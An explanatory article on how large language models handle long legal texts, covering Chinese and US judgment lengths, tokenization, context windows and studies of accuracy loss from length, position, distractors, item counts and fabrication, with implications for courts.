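# How accurately large language models read long legal documents, and why it matters for courts

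## How long legal documents are and how language models take them in

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Courts, lawyers and litigants increasingly use them to search, summarise and analyse legal documents, many of which are long. Length matters because a model can take in only so much text at once, and its accuracy can fall as the text grows, even when all of it fits.

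The size limit mostly no longer matters for a single judgment, since one of several thousand characters fits easily into any current model. A case record, meaning all the documents filed or issued in one case, may not fit. Some US civil rights records exceed a million tokens (the units in which models read text), and the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models accept about a million. Even when a document fits, the model may not use it correctly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells its customers in *Context windows* that more context "isn't automatically better", and that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

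### Tokens, words and characters

Before a model processes a text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, one token of English text is about four characters or three-quarters of a word. These are estimates, and even a capital letter or a space before a word can change how the text is divided.

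In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 cases in which the US Supreme Court overruled an earlier decision, meaning it declared that courts should no longer follow it. The median case is 17,607 words long, or about 23,500 tokens at 0.75 English words per token. The true token count is probably somewhat higher, since legal citations are full of numbers and abbreviations that break into short tokens.

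The character is the convenient unit for Chinese text. DeepSeek's *token usage* estimates that one Chinese character is about 0.6 token. The average document in *JuDGE* (2025), a dataset of 2,505 Chinese criminal cases, has 1,742 characters, or about 1,050 tokens by that estimate. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) compares five tokenizers on the same Chinese text and reports between 1.29 characters per token (Llama 3) and 1.54 (DeepSeek R1). At those rates, the average *JuDGE* document has between 1,130 and 1,350 tokens, so DeepSeek's estimate is on the low side.

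In the measurements of *M-GATE* (2026), Chinese, Japanese and Korean text uses roughly 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English. But a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, and the text needs fewer characters, so these ratios don't mean that a Chinese judgment takes several times as many tokens as an English one with the same content.

### The context window

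The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. It has to hold the document, the instructions, the question, the earlier conversation and the model's answer, along with the intermediate tokens that a reasoning model generates before its visible answer. This leaves less room for the document than the advertised figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 2026 model's window as 1,050,000 tokens but its maximum input as 922,000. The difference of 128,000 tokens equals the model's maximum output.

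The size of a model's context window depends partly on the product through which a person uses it. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a window of 500,000 tokens in ordinary chat, a million in the programming tool Claude Code and 200,000 in Claude Cowork. Claude Fable 5.2 has a million in all three. Research papers also report different windows for the same model. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley list OpenAI's GPT-5 with 128,000 tokens, while *GAVEL*, a study by Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) of how well models summarise lawsuits, lists it with 400,000.

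When a text is too long for a model to take in at once, OpenAI advises users to shorten, divide or summarise it first. Some products reduce the text automatically. On paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude summarises the earlier part of a conversation as it approaches the limit, and Claude's "projects" feature loads only the content that a search picks out as relevant. This is convenient for most purposes, but a lawyer who has uploaded a case file may be getting answers based on a summary or a selection while believing that the model is using the whole file.

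### How long the documents are

The shortest texts in common use are the fact descriptions used in legal judgment prediction, the task of predicting the charge, statute, sentence or outcome from the facts of a case. *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2024) gives average lengths for two Chinese criminal datasets, CAIL2018, which has one defendant per case, and MultiLJP, which has an average of 3.71. Lou, Wang and colleagues also give the maximum length for MultiLJP in their work on *ZipLJP*, a method for compressing such descriptions. The longest texts are the civil rights records that Dou and colleagues used. A single lawsuit of this kind can contain dozens of documents, and one 2025 case with only 14 is about as long as five novels.

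| Documents | Length | Approximate tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of Chinese criminal cases with one defendant (CAIL2018) | average 441 characters | 265 | *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* |
| Whole Chinese criminal judgments | average 1,742 characters | 1,050 | *JuDGE* |
| Facts of Chinese criminal cases with several defendants (MultiLJP) | average 3,041 characters; longest 98,688 | 1,800; longest 59,000 | Lou and colleagues |
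| US Supreme Court cases that overruled a precedent | median 17,607 words; longest 116,455 | 23,500; longest 155,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Records of US civil rights lawsuits | often above 100,000 tokens; some above 1,000,000 | as given | Dou and colleagues |

The token figures for the first four rows are calculated at 0.6 tokens per Chinese character and 0.75 English words per token. With the least efficient tokenizer in the Arcee comparison, the longest MultiLJP description would be about 76,500 tokens instead of 59,000.

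Average lengths hide the very long documents that cause trouble. The longest description in MultiLJP is more than thirty times the average, and the longest Supreme Court case would overflow a 128,000-token window, although the median case would fill less than a fifth of it. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Lawformer* that fact descriptions in the Chinese criminal and civil cases they examined averaged 1,260 tokens. They built a new dataset because the cases in CAIL2018 were much shorter than real ones, so a good score on CAIL2018 is weak evidence that a model can read long case files.

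### The parts of a judgment

Most judgments follow a set order. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the four parts of a Chinese first-instance civil judgment. The header names the court and the parties and states the plaintiff's claims. The second part gives the facts the court has established from the evidence. In the third part, the reasoning, the court applies the law and sometimes states the point in dispute. In the last part, the result, the court rules on each claim.

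The parts of a judgment differ greatly in length. In the average *JuDGE* document, the facts take 652 characters, the reasoning 282 and the result 207. Hong Kong judgments are even more uneven. For *HKJudge*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate students of legal linguistics label every sentence in 4,000 criminal judgments by its function. About 60% of sentences stated facts, 28% gave reasoning and 3.6% gave the result, while the rest were procedural or formulaic. The average judgment had 73 sentences, so the result took up two or three of them.

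This order separates the sentence that decides a claim from the fact it depends on. To build their dataset, the *LexPilot* researchers took the disputed point from the reasoning and then went back to the facts for the relevant details. In one example, Chen's sheep ate a farmer's crops, the farmer took one of the sheep in retaliation, and the two signed a document after the police mediated. Days later, Chen carried off 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks. Whether the farmer can recover their value, 4,500 yuan, depends on whether the document gave the cornstalks to Chen. In a judgment, the document's terms belong among the facts and the ruling comes at the end, so someone who reads the ending carefully but skims the facts will not understand why the claim succeeded or failed.

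In an average *JuDGE* judgment, fewer than a thousand characters separate the first fact from the result. In a Supreme Court opinion, the gap can be tens of pages, and Zhang, Savelka and Ashley stress that the reasoning is spread across pages that the reader must connect. In a case record, the fact and the ruling may be in different documents filed years apart.

Judgments also contain statements that can be mistaken for the court's own. An advocate's argument and a judge's reasoning can use nearly the same words, and Xuan and colleagues note that telling them apart tends to depend on who is speaking. Even after several rounds of training, their annotators struggled to decide whether some sentences recorded an admission by the defence or merely an assertion. Appeal judgments repeat the lower court's facts, reasoning and result, so a judgment that replaces a prison term may contain both the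 old term and the new one. US opinions come with concurrences and dissents, and a dissent may argue at length for the outcome that the Court rejected.

When a record exceeded the model's context window, Dou and colleagues followed earlier research and cut text from the end of each document in proportion to its length. Because this treats all documents alike, it can remove the ruling, which normally comes at the end of an order or judgment.

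### Precision, recall and F1

Most researchers score what a model extracts from a judgment using three measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of the items the model reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the items it should have reported that it did report. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score.

Xuan and colleagues score models on three kinds of item in the result of a judgment: charges, prison terms and fines. Suppose, as an invented example, that a court convicts a defendant of burglary and theft, imposes 30 months for the burglary and 6 months for the theft, and adds a fine of HK$5,000. There are five items to find. A model reports four: burglary, theft, 30 months and a fine of HK$50,000. Three of the four are right, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Three of the five have been found, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

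F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The missing 6 months is an omission, a relevant fact in the source that the model leaves out, and it lowers only recall. The fine of HK$50,000 is a fabrication, something the source does not contain. It lowers precision because the reported fine is wrong, and it also lowers recall because the model missed the true fine.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A very cautious model that reported only the burglary would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. The ordinary average would be 0.6, while F1 would be 0.33.

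F1 scores from different studies are not directly comparable if the studies use different rules for what counts as correct. Xuan and colleagues accept an item if it is of the right type and shares at least 80% of its tokens with the annotators' version, up to a limit on length, whereas Dou and colleagues give half credit when one version of a single-value item merely contains the other. Scores also depend on how they are averaged. Micro-F1 pools every decision, so common charges dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each charge, which gives a rare offence the same weight as theft.

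### From 512 tokens to a million

Until about 2020, the standard language models for this kind of work, such as Google's BERT, could read at most 512 tokens, about 2% of the median case in the Supreme Court collection. In Xiao and colleagues' data, 64% of Chinese fact descriptions were longer than 512 tokens, and the usual remedy was to cut off the text past that limit.

The obstacle was the amount of computation needed for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others. If every token attends to every other, doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. Lawformer, which Xiao and colleagues trained on some 23 million Chinese criminal and civil case documents, avoided this by restricting most tokens to a window of neighbours on either side. Some windows had gaps so that they reached further. A few chosen tokens, such as those of a question about the text,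 still attended to everything. Computation then grew in proportion to length, and Lawformer could read 4,096 tokens.

The gain depended on the task. In predicting criminal charges, Lawformer reached a micro-F1 of 95.4, against 94.8 for BERT, which read only the first 512 tokens. Macro-F1 rose more, from 68.2 to 72.1, but a 512-token model trained on the same legal texts reached 70.8, so more than half of that improvement probably came from legal training rather than length. The advantage was clearer in searching for similar cases, where the candidate cases averaged 6,319 tokens. Lawformer read up to 3,072 tokens of each candidate, less than half the average length, and the older models read up to 409. Lawformer scored 57.4 on mean average precision, which measures how near the top of the list the relevant cases appear, and the best of the other models scored 50.8.

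Context windows then grew quickly as attention and memory use became even more efficient. By 2025, models in Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT families accepted a million tokens, and Anthropic followed, as announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. A million tokens is about 240 times what Lawformer could read and more than forty times the length of the median Supreme Court case, though the largest civil rights records still do not fit.

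## Why accuracy can fall as the input grows

A model may read a document inaccurately even if the document fits in its million-token window. Long-context performance, or how well a model uses the information in a long input, falls in most tests as the input grows. The fall has several causes, because a long text usually differs from a short one in more than length. The relevant passage may be far from the question, other passages may resemble it, and the question may depend on more facts. Researchers have tried to vary these factors one at a time, mostly with encyclopaedia articles, essays and artificial puzzles, where the causes are easier to separate than in a case file.

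### Attention and its dilution

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that it can relate tokens to one another through attention. A single attention operation updates one token's vector in four steps.

1. The model computes a query from the vector of the token it is updating. It also computes a key and a value from the vector of every token it can draw on. Queries and keys are for matching, and values carry the content to pass on.
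2. It compares the query with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, then scales the result by a constant. This gives each token a score, s, which is high when query and key match well.
3. It turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax, in which exp(s) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power s:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

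4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. The sum goes into the updated vector.

The attention weights are always positive and add up to 1, so every token added to the input, even an irrelevant one, takes some weight away from the rest.

Suppose a question asks for the date of a contract and one passage gives it. For simplicity, each passage counts as a single token. The relevant passage has a score of 4, and every other passage has a score of 0. Since exp(4) is 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant passage gets a weight of 54.6 / (54.6 + 10), or 0.85, when there are ten others.

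| Irrelevant passages | Sum in the denominator | Weight of the relevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.6 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 154.6 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1,054.6 | 0.05 |

Passages that resemble the right one reduce its weight far more than irrelevant passages do. If four passages giving the dates of other contracts, each with a score of 3, join the ten irrelevant ones, the weight on the right passage drops from 0.85 to 0.38. It would take 80 more irrelevant passages to do the same.

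A real model is more complex than this example. It runs many attention operations in parallel in each of dozens of successive layers, and each operation has its own queries and keys. The scores come from training, which can make the differences between them larger. With a score of 8.6 instead of 4, the relevant passage would keep its weight of 0.85 among 1,000 others. The example also ignores the information a model has about each token's position. A reasoning model can copy a passage into its intermediate tokens, which puts the passage close to the answer.

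Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, turn dilution into a rough formula. They assume that relevant text receives attention in proportion to its share of the tokens, so 256 relevant tokens in an input of 2,048 would get an eighth. If a question needs two such pieces of evidence, the chance of success would scale with the square of that share, 1/64. In their tests, however, GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions with the answer in one passage fell only from 63.5% to 57.0% as the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Because a model can compensate for dilution to this extent, dilution is a reason to expect more errors on long inputs but does not predict how many.

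### Where the passage stands

The softmax formula alone does not account for order, so shuffling the passages leaves the sum unchanged. But a model needs word order to interpret text, so developers build position into the calculation, and accuracy turns out to depend on where a passage appears.

Liu and colleagues described this position effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2024). They gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through the stack. The models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect could lower the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by more than 20 percentage points. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reports a smaller loss for Vicuna-7B, an older open model, whose accuracy fell from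 62.8% to 51.3% when the answer moved from the first to the fifteenth of 20 documents.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models. They asked 500 questions in each of four languages and placed the answer in one of five positions among 20 documents. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions when it ran without extended reasoning.

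| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (a very small model) | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

For most models the curve was still U-shaped but much shallower. It flattened further when Li and colleagues let DeepSeek's models reason at length before answering. They looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these questions and to pick out the most relevant document in 28%. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the 19 other documents were random picks from the same dataset and few could be mistaken for the right one.

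The U-shaped pattern returns more clearly when the search is harder. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. They used BABILong, a test that scatters simple factual sentences through the prose of old books, at lengths of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three models were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle, where Jev scored 80.4%. These inputs are much shorter than a million-token window, and shorter than the median Supreme Court case described earlier.

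Accuracy also differs between the two ends of the U. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that large models reading natural text usually do better with the end of the input, though it also reports a case of the reverse. If that holds for court documents, a model given a judgment followed by a question would use the result at the end of the judgment more reliably than the claims near the beginning.

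A passage's position in the input does not always affect accuracy. For *Context Rot* (2025), researchers at Chroma, a company that builds search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They hid one sentence at 11 positions in long texts and found no notable difference in accuracy between positions. The task was simple, with only one sentence to find and no conflicting evidence. The effect of position therefore probably depends on how hard the passage is to recognise, which may explain why its measured size varies between studies.

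### Distractors

A distractor is text that resembles the needed passage but does not answer the question. In one of Chroma's experiments, the question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the hidden answer was to write every week. The researchers wrote four distractors: a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believed in.

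One distractor lowered accuracy, all four together lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. The softmax example would suggest this, since a near match gets much more weight than an irrelevant passage. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and two of the four appeared most often in the models' wrong answers.

When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The first kind of failure is much less dangerous for a lawyer because it prompts them to search by hand.

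Chroma also varied how closely the question's wording matched the answer's, and accuracy fell faster with input length when the match was loose. People who ask about a document they have not read rarely know its exact wording, so loosely matched questions are probably closer to ordinary use than questions that share key words with the answer.

The experiment used only one question and four distractors for each collection of text, all written by hand, and Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs need good search. But similar mistakes are easy to imagine in a court record, where the right statement by the wrong speaker, or a term that a later order replaced, would act as a distractor just as the professor's advice did.

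### Length alone

A model may find the right passage in a long text and still answer wrongly. Du, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They took short problems that models usually handle well, including school mathematics, programming tasks and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They put the evidence for each problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with unrelated essays.

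In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recited both perfectly in 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, a less distracting filler, and Llama still lost 48 points at 30,000 spaces when it had to add up three variables from a list. In one example, a model was told that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, then given 25,000 spaces, then asked for x3 if it equals x2 plus 46. The model restated all of this correctly, including that x2 is 100, and then concluded that it did not have the value of x2.

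Finally, they blocked attention to the filler, so that the model could draw only on the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy on MMLU still fell by 21.1 points from 62.8%. Dilution cannot explain this, because blocked tokens take no share of the softmax weights. Only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed. Du and colleagues link the loss to a bias towards certain positions that models acquire in training. Distance does not explain every loss either, because Llama lost up to 20 points when they put the evidence right next to the question and all the spaces before both.

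Llama recited the evidence and solved the problems in separate runs, so the experiment shows that it could retrieve the evidence when asked, but not that it did so while solving the problem. Llama and another small model, Mistral-7B, lost accuracy on every task, but results for the larger commercial models varied widely. With 30,000 spaces, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in mathematics and 1.0 on MMLU, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in mathematics and lost 3.9 on MMLU. Neither lost accuracy when adding up variables. Anthropic's Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU but no more than 6 on any other task. The Claude figures may contain a mistake, since the paper gives identical results for two different tasks.

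### The number of items

Some questions, such as how many payments appear in a set of bank statements, require a model to go through the entire input. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested 16 models on eight tasks of this kind, such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given that item alone, so that no single item was difficult. They then gave the models between 2 and 2,000 items at once and accepted only exactly correct totals.

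With fewer than 50 items, the average success rate was above 60% in every task except arithmetic. Every model's success rate dropped noticeably beyond 200 items and was below 20% at 2,000. Averaged over all item counts, GPT-5 did best at 81.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 60.3%.

Adding items also adds tokens, so the researchers lengthened each item with irrelevant sentences, from an average of 136 tokens to 326. With the same number of items, the success rate hardly changed, although the input was more than twice as long. Across the tests, success had a correlation of -0.61 with the number of items and -0.37 with length, but the correlation with length almost vanished when the number of items stayed the same. For cost reasons, this part of the study left out the most expensive models, and it did not use extremely long inputs.

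Part of the collapse occurs because a longer input gives the model more items to get right. A model that judged each item correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of 20 items right 82% of the time but all of 200 items right only 13% of the time. The drop should be less extreme for tasks that do not require every item to be right, because some errors would cancel out in a total and a summary does not need an exact count. Formatting also contributed, as nearly 30% of the outputs at 2,000 items could not be parsed in the required format.

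The models seldom warned users that they had skipped items. In a version that asked for a judgment on each item before the total, 171 of 4,620 runs left some items out, and the model suggested working in batches in only 27 of those. A user who asked about 1,000 entries would usually have received a confident total with no sign that anything was missing.

### Questions that need several facts

Longer inputs reduce accuracy more when the answer depends on several passages. Dhara and Sheth compared SQuAD, where each answer is in a single passage, with HotpotQA, whose "multi-hop" questions require a model to combine facts from different documents. As the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's score fell by 6.5 points on SQuAD and by 27 points on HotpotQA, from 57.5% to 30.5%.

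This is weak evidence for long documents, since 2,048 tokens is only a few pages and each set had only 200 questions. For each question, the researchers kept up to 256 tokens of text around the answer and filled the rest of the input with unrelated text. This design is also flawed because the text they kept may not contain all the facts needed to answer a multi-hop question. The model may have guessed correctly when it could see little besides the answer, and lost that advantage when the unrelated text was added.

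Newer models show a similar pattern on questions that need more steps. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests how well models follow links through large networks. With low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100% of the shallowest multiple-choice questions correctly and 65% of the deepest. The 65% figure is based on few questions, and its margin of error runs from 46% to 81%.

### Fabrication at greater length

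The largest of these studies measured what models do when the documents don't contain the answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, processed 172 billion tokens with 35 open-weight models, meaning models whose files anyone can download. He used templates to generate documents from a database of invented facts, so he knew the correct answer to every question. Some questions asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

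All 35 models were tested with 32,000 tokens of documents, and the 26 that could accept 128,000 tokens were also tested at that length. The median drop in overall accuracy among those 26 was 10.4 points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. A very small Llama model scored slightly better at the longer length, but it was wrong most of the time at both.

When the input grew to 128,000 tokens, fabrication rose in 19 of the 26 models, comparing each model at the settings where it fabricated least. The median change, calculated from Roig's figures for each model, was an increase of about 4 percentage points. The best model, GLM 4.5, went from 1.2% to 3.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 42% to 54%. The other seven models fabricated less at the longer length. Most of them performed poorly at both lengths, but GLM 4.7 did not, and its rate fell from 16% to 10%.

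At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested fabricated at least 10% of the time. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000. A user who had tried it only at the two shorter lengths would have had little warning of the last increase.

Roig also found that a model can be good at finding facts and still invent answers when a fact is missing. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about a single document, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer in the text. Someone who checks a model only by asking for things known to be in the file would miss this problem.

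The study lengthened the input by adding documents from the same templates. These documents probably resembled one another, so distractors and items increased along with tokens. The study is a good guide to what happens when a user uploads more files, at least with open-weight models of that generation, but it cannot show how much of the decline comes from length itself.

### How studies separate length from difficulty

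Researchers most often isolate the effect of length by padding the input. They keep the problem and the evidence the same and add irrelevant text, as Du and colleagues did. Any change in accuracy must then come from the added text. *TAEC* (2026), a study of question answering over document pages, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions and pages while adding different amounts of text from unrelated documents. The model's accuracy was 78.8% with nothing added, 74.8% with 16,000 extra tokens and 73.6% with 32,000.

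Padding can mislead in either direction. Unrelated text is easier to ignore than other documents from the same lawsuit, so a padded test may understate how much accuracy falls in real use. But 25,000 blank spaces are unlike almost anything a model saw in training, so a failure on them may be a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary documents. Padded tests also cannot cover questions that depend on the whole text, because the evidence stays short.

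The alternative is to compare naturally short documents with naturally long ones. The text is then realistic, but the questions usually differ too. Duan and colleagues sorted the examples in LongBench, a collection of reading tasks, by length. Jev scored 93.5% on those between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on those around 20,000. The long examples were different tasks from the short ones, so they may have been harder for reasons other than length.

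Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, present natural length as the more rigorous method, but their study shows the risk that texts of different lengths also require different kinds of reading. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 SQuAD questions about short passages and 500 NarrativeQA questions about long stories, which averaged 95,000 tokens. They report that the model's F1 score fell from about 0.56 to 0.30 between 40% and 50% of its context window. The change of dataset cannot explain that drop, because only NarrativeQA covers that range, but longer stories may also come with harder questions.

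Careful design can reduce this problem. For *LongBench Pro* (2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues collected real English and Chinese documents at six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and wrote the same number of questions for each of 25 types of task at every length. Scores at different lengths therefore cover the same mix of tasks. The documents still differ, however, and each combination of task, language and length has only five questions, which makes the benchmark more useful for averages than for any single task. They found that, across 46 models, the length a model can use effectively is typically shorter than the length its developer advertises.

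Researchers can also keep the length fixed and vary the difficulty. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) uses logic puzzles that require a model to apply rules in sequence. In the original puzzles, proof length and text length were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.97. The researchers removed this correlation by asking questions that needed proofs of different depths about the same text. Length and depth each lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models, by comparable amounts. On this evidence, when accuracy falls in a test whose texts vary naturally in length, the decline is likely due partly to length and partly to harder questions.

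Cutting a document to fit a model's context window can make the model appear to fail because of the document's length when the real cause is missing evidence. If the cut removes the answer, the question becomes impossible to answer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that some researchers conclude from the position effect that the middle of a text is the right part to remove, but a model that uses the middle badly may still need it.

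### Which declines persist in newer models

The position effect has shrunk the most, from more than 20 points for GPT-3.5 to about 2 for GPT-5.2 in the same kind of test. Irrelevant text alone also seems to cause only a small loss in recent commercial models, such as five points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Distractors and exhaustive searches still cause large losses.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on inputs of about 128,000 tokens. One task gave the models about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked them to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. The researchers then added eight decoys, each a run of five with one pair in the wrong order, and either scattered them through the list or placed them close to the correct run. The table shows accuracy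 on 100 problems at high reasoning effort.

| Version of the task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Eight decoys, scattered | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Eight decoys, next to the correct run | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The same eight decoys severely reduced accuracy when scattered through the text but did not reduce it when grouped. Jain and Velingker suspect that a group of near matches forms a distinctive region that a model can find quickly and examine closely. When the decoys are scattered, the model has to check each candidate in a different part of the text.

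Accuracy also depended on the wording of the request. In a related task, Gemini's accuracy fell from 93% to 59% when the researchers asked for all matching sequences instead of any one, even though there was still only one to find. Likewise, listing every order in a file is harder than finding one, because the model has to rule out everything else.

The main cause of failure was running out of output tokens, because the researchers allowed 16,000 for reasoning and answer together. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score rose from 62% to 92% on the version without decoys. But it dropped to 10% when the researchers shortened the strings and fit 60,000 of them into the same number of input tokens. As in the counting tests, the number of things to check mattered more than the length in tokens.

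The near-total collapse also seems specific to artificial lists. When Jain and Velingker built the task from the words of real documents, scattered decoys lowered Opus from 61% to 49%, left GPT-5.4 at 36%, and did not hurt Gemini, which was already close to failing. All three did much better when the decoys were grouped together. Real prose was harder to begin with, and a few decoys added less to the difficulty.

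None of these experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Duan and colleagues included two smaller GPT-6 models in their wider benchmark, but not in their tests of length and position. The position effect shrank roughly tenfold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, so figures for older models may well overstate the losses in the newest ones. The size of the overstatement probably depends on the task, because models have improved much faster at simple searches than at tasks that require checking many similar items.

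## Finding a stated fact or passage in a long judgment

The simplest task for a model reading a judgment is to find something the court stated, such as how much it awarded or which parent received custody. The model has to find the right passage and report it accurately, but it needs no legal reasoning. Tests on Chinese, French, Italian and Canadian decisions suggest that models usually manage this when the judgment states the fact once and clearly. They do worse when a judgment contains several similar statements, or when the user wants a complete list.

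### Long Chinese judgments in 2024

*InternLM-Law* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the few tests limited to long judgments. The paper introduces a small Chinese legal model of the same name, built by training a general model on more than a million legal questions and tasks. The test has three questions on each of 20 Chinese judgments of over 20,000 characters, more than eleven times the length of the average *JuDGE* document. Every answer is in the judgment, and no question requires the model to combine passages.

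InternLM-Law reached an F1 of 84.73%, and DISC-Law, a Chinese legal model from 2023, reached 36.72%. Three older legal models could not process texts of this length. Length is no longer an obstacle, because 20,000 Chinese characters are between 12,000 and 15,500 tokens at the rates given earlier, less than 2% of a million-token window.

Some of InternLM-Law's lead may come from its training data rather than from better reading of long texts. The data included 20,000 examples of the same kind of exercise, in which the model is given a judgment and a question and extracts the relevant content. Fei and colleagues also compared only legal models on the long judgments, although they tested GPT-4 and other general models elsewhere in the paper.

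A 60-question test can show very little beyond the ranking of the models. If each answer were simply right or wrong and a model got 51 right (85%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 92%, so the model might be wrong once in twelve answers or once in four. The questions also come in threes from the same judgment. If a model that misreads a judgment tends to miss all three, the test is closer to 20 independent observations, and the interval widens to between 64% and 95%. Even a perfect score on 60 independent questions would be compatible with a true error rate of 5%. The 48-point gap between the two models is too large to be chance, but the test is too small to show how accuracy changes with the length of the judgment or the position of the answer.

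### Choosing between several stated outcomes

Appeal judgments are harder because they also repeat the lower court's result. Zambrano (2025) faced this problem in *The Judge Variable*, which studies whether the judge's identity affects child custody decisions in French appeal courts. Zambrano used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to extract the outcomes of more than 10,000 cases. For each child, the model had to report where the child lived just before the appeal and where the appeal court decided the child should live.

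Zambrano annotated 500 rulings by hand as the reference, and third-year law students did the same task for comparison. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. A plain percentage would be misleading because about 67% of the rulings in the dataset gave custody to the mother, so a program that always answered "mother" would be right about two-thirds of the time.

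| Who extracted the outcome | Kappa, outcome before appeal | Shared custody found, before appeal | Kappa, outcome of appeal | Shared custody found, appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 0.64 | 63 of 70 | 0.89 | 48 of 49 |
| Llama, shortest instructions | 0.69 | 51 of 82 | 0.85 | 56 of 65 |
| Llama, longest instructions | 0.86 | 70 of 82 | 0.87 | 64 of 65 |

The model was about as accurate as the students in identifying the appeal court's own decision. The earlier outcome was harder for both to identify, because the judgments often recount several previous decisions, some of which a court had since reversed or modified. The reader has to work out which one was in force when the appeal began.

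With the shortest instructions (337 tokens), the model was right every time it labelled a pre-appeal ruling as shared custody, but it missed 31 of the 82 shared-custody rulings, and one in five of its "mother" labels was wrong. It probably chose the most common outcome when it was unsure. With instructions of 1,403 tokens, it found most of the rulings it had missed. The judgments were the same, so the earlier mistakes were not due to the judgments' length alone.

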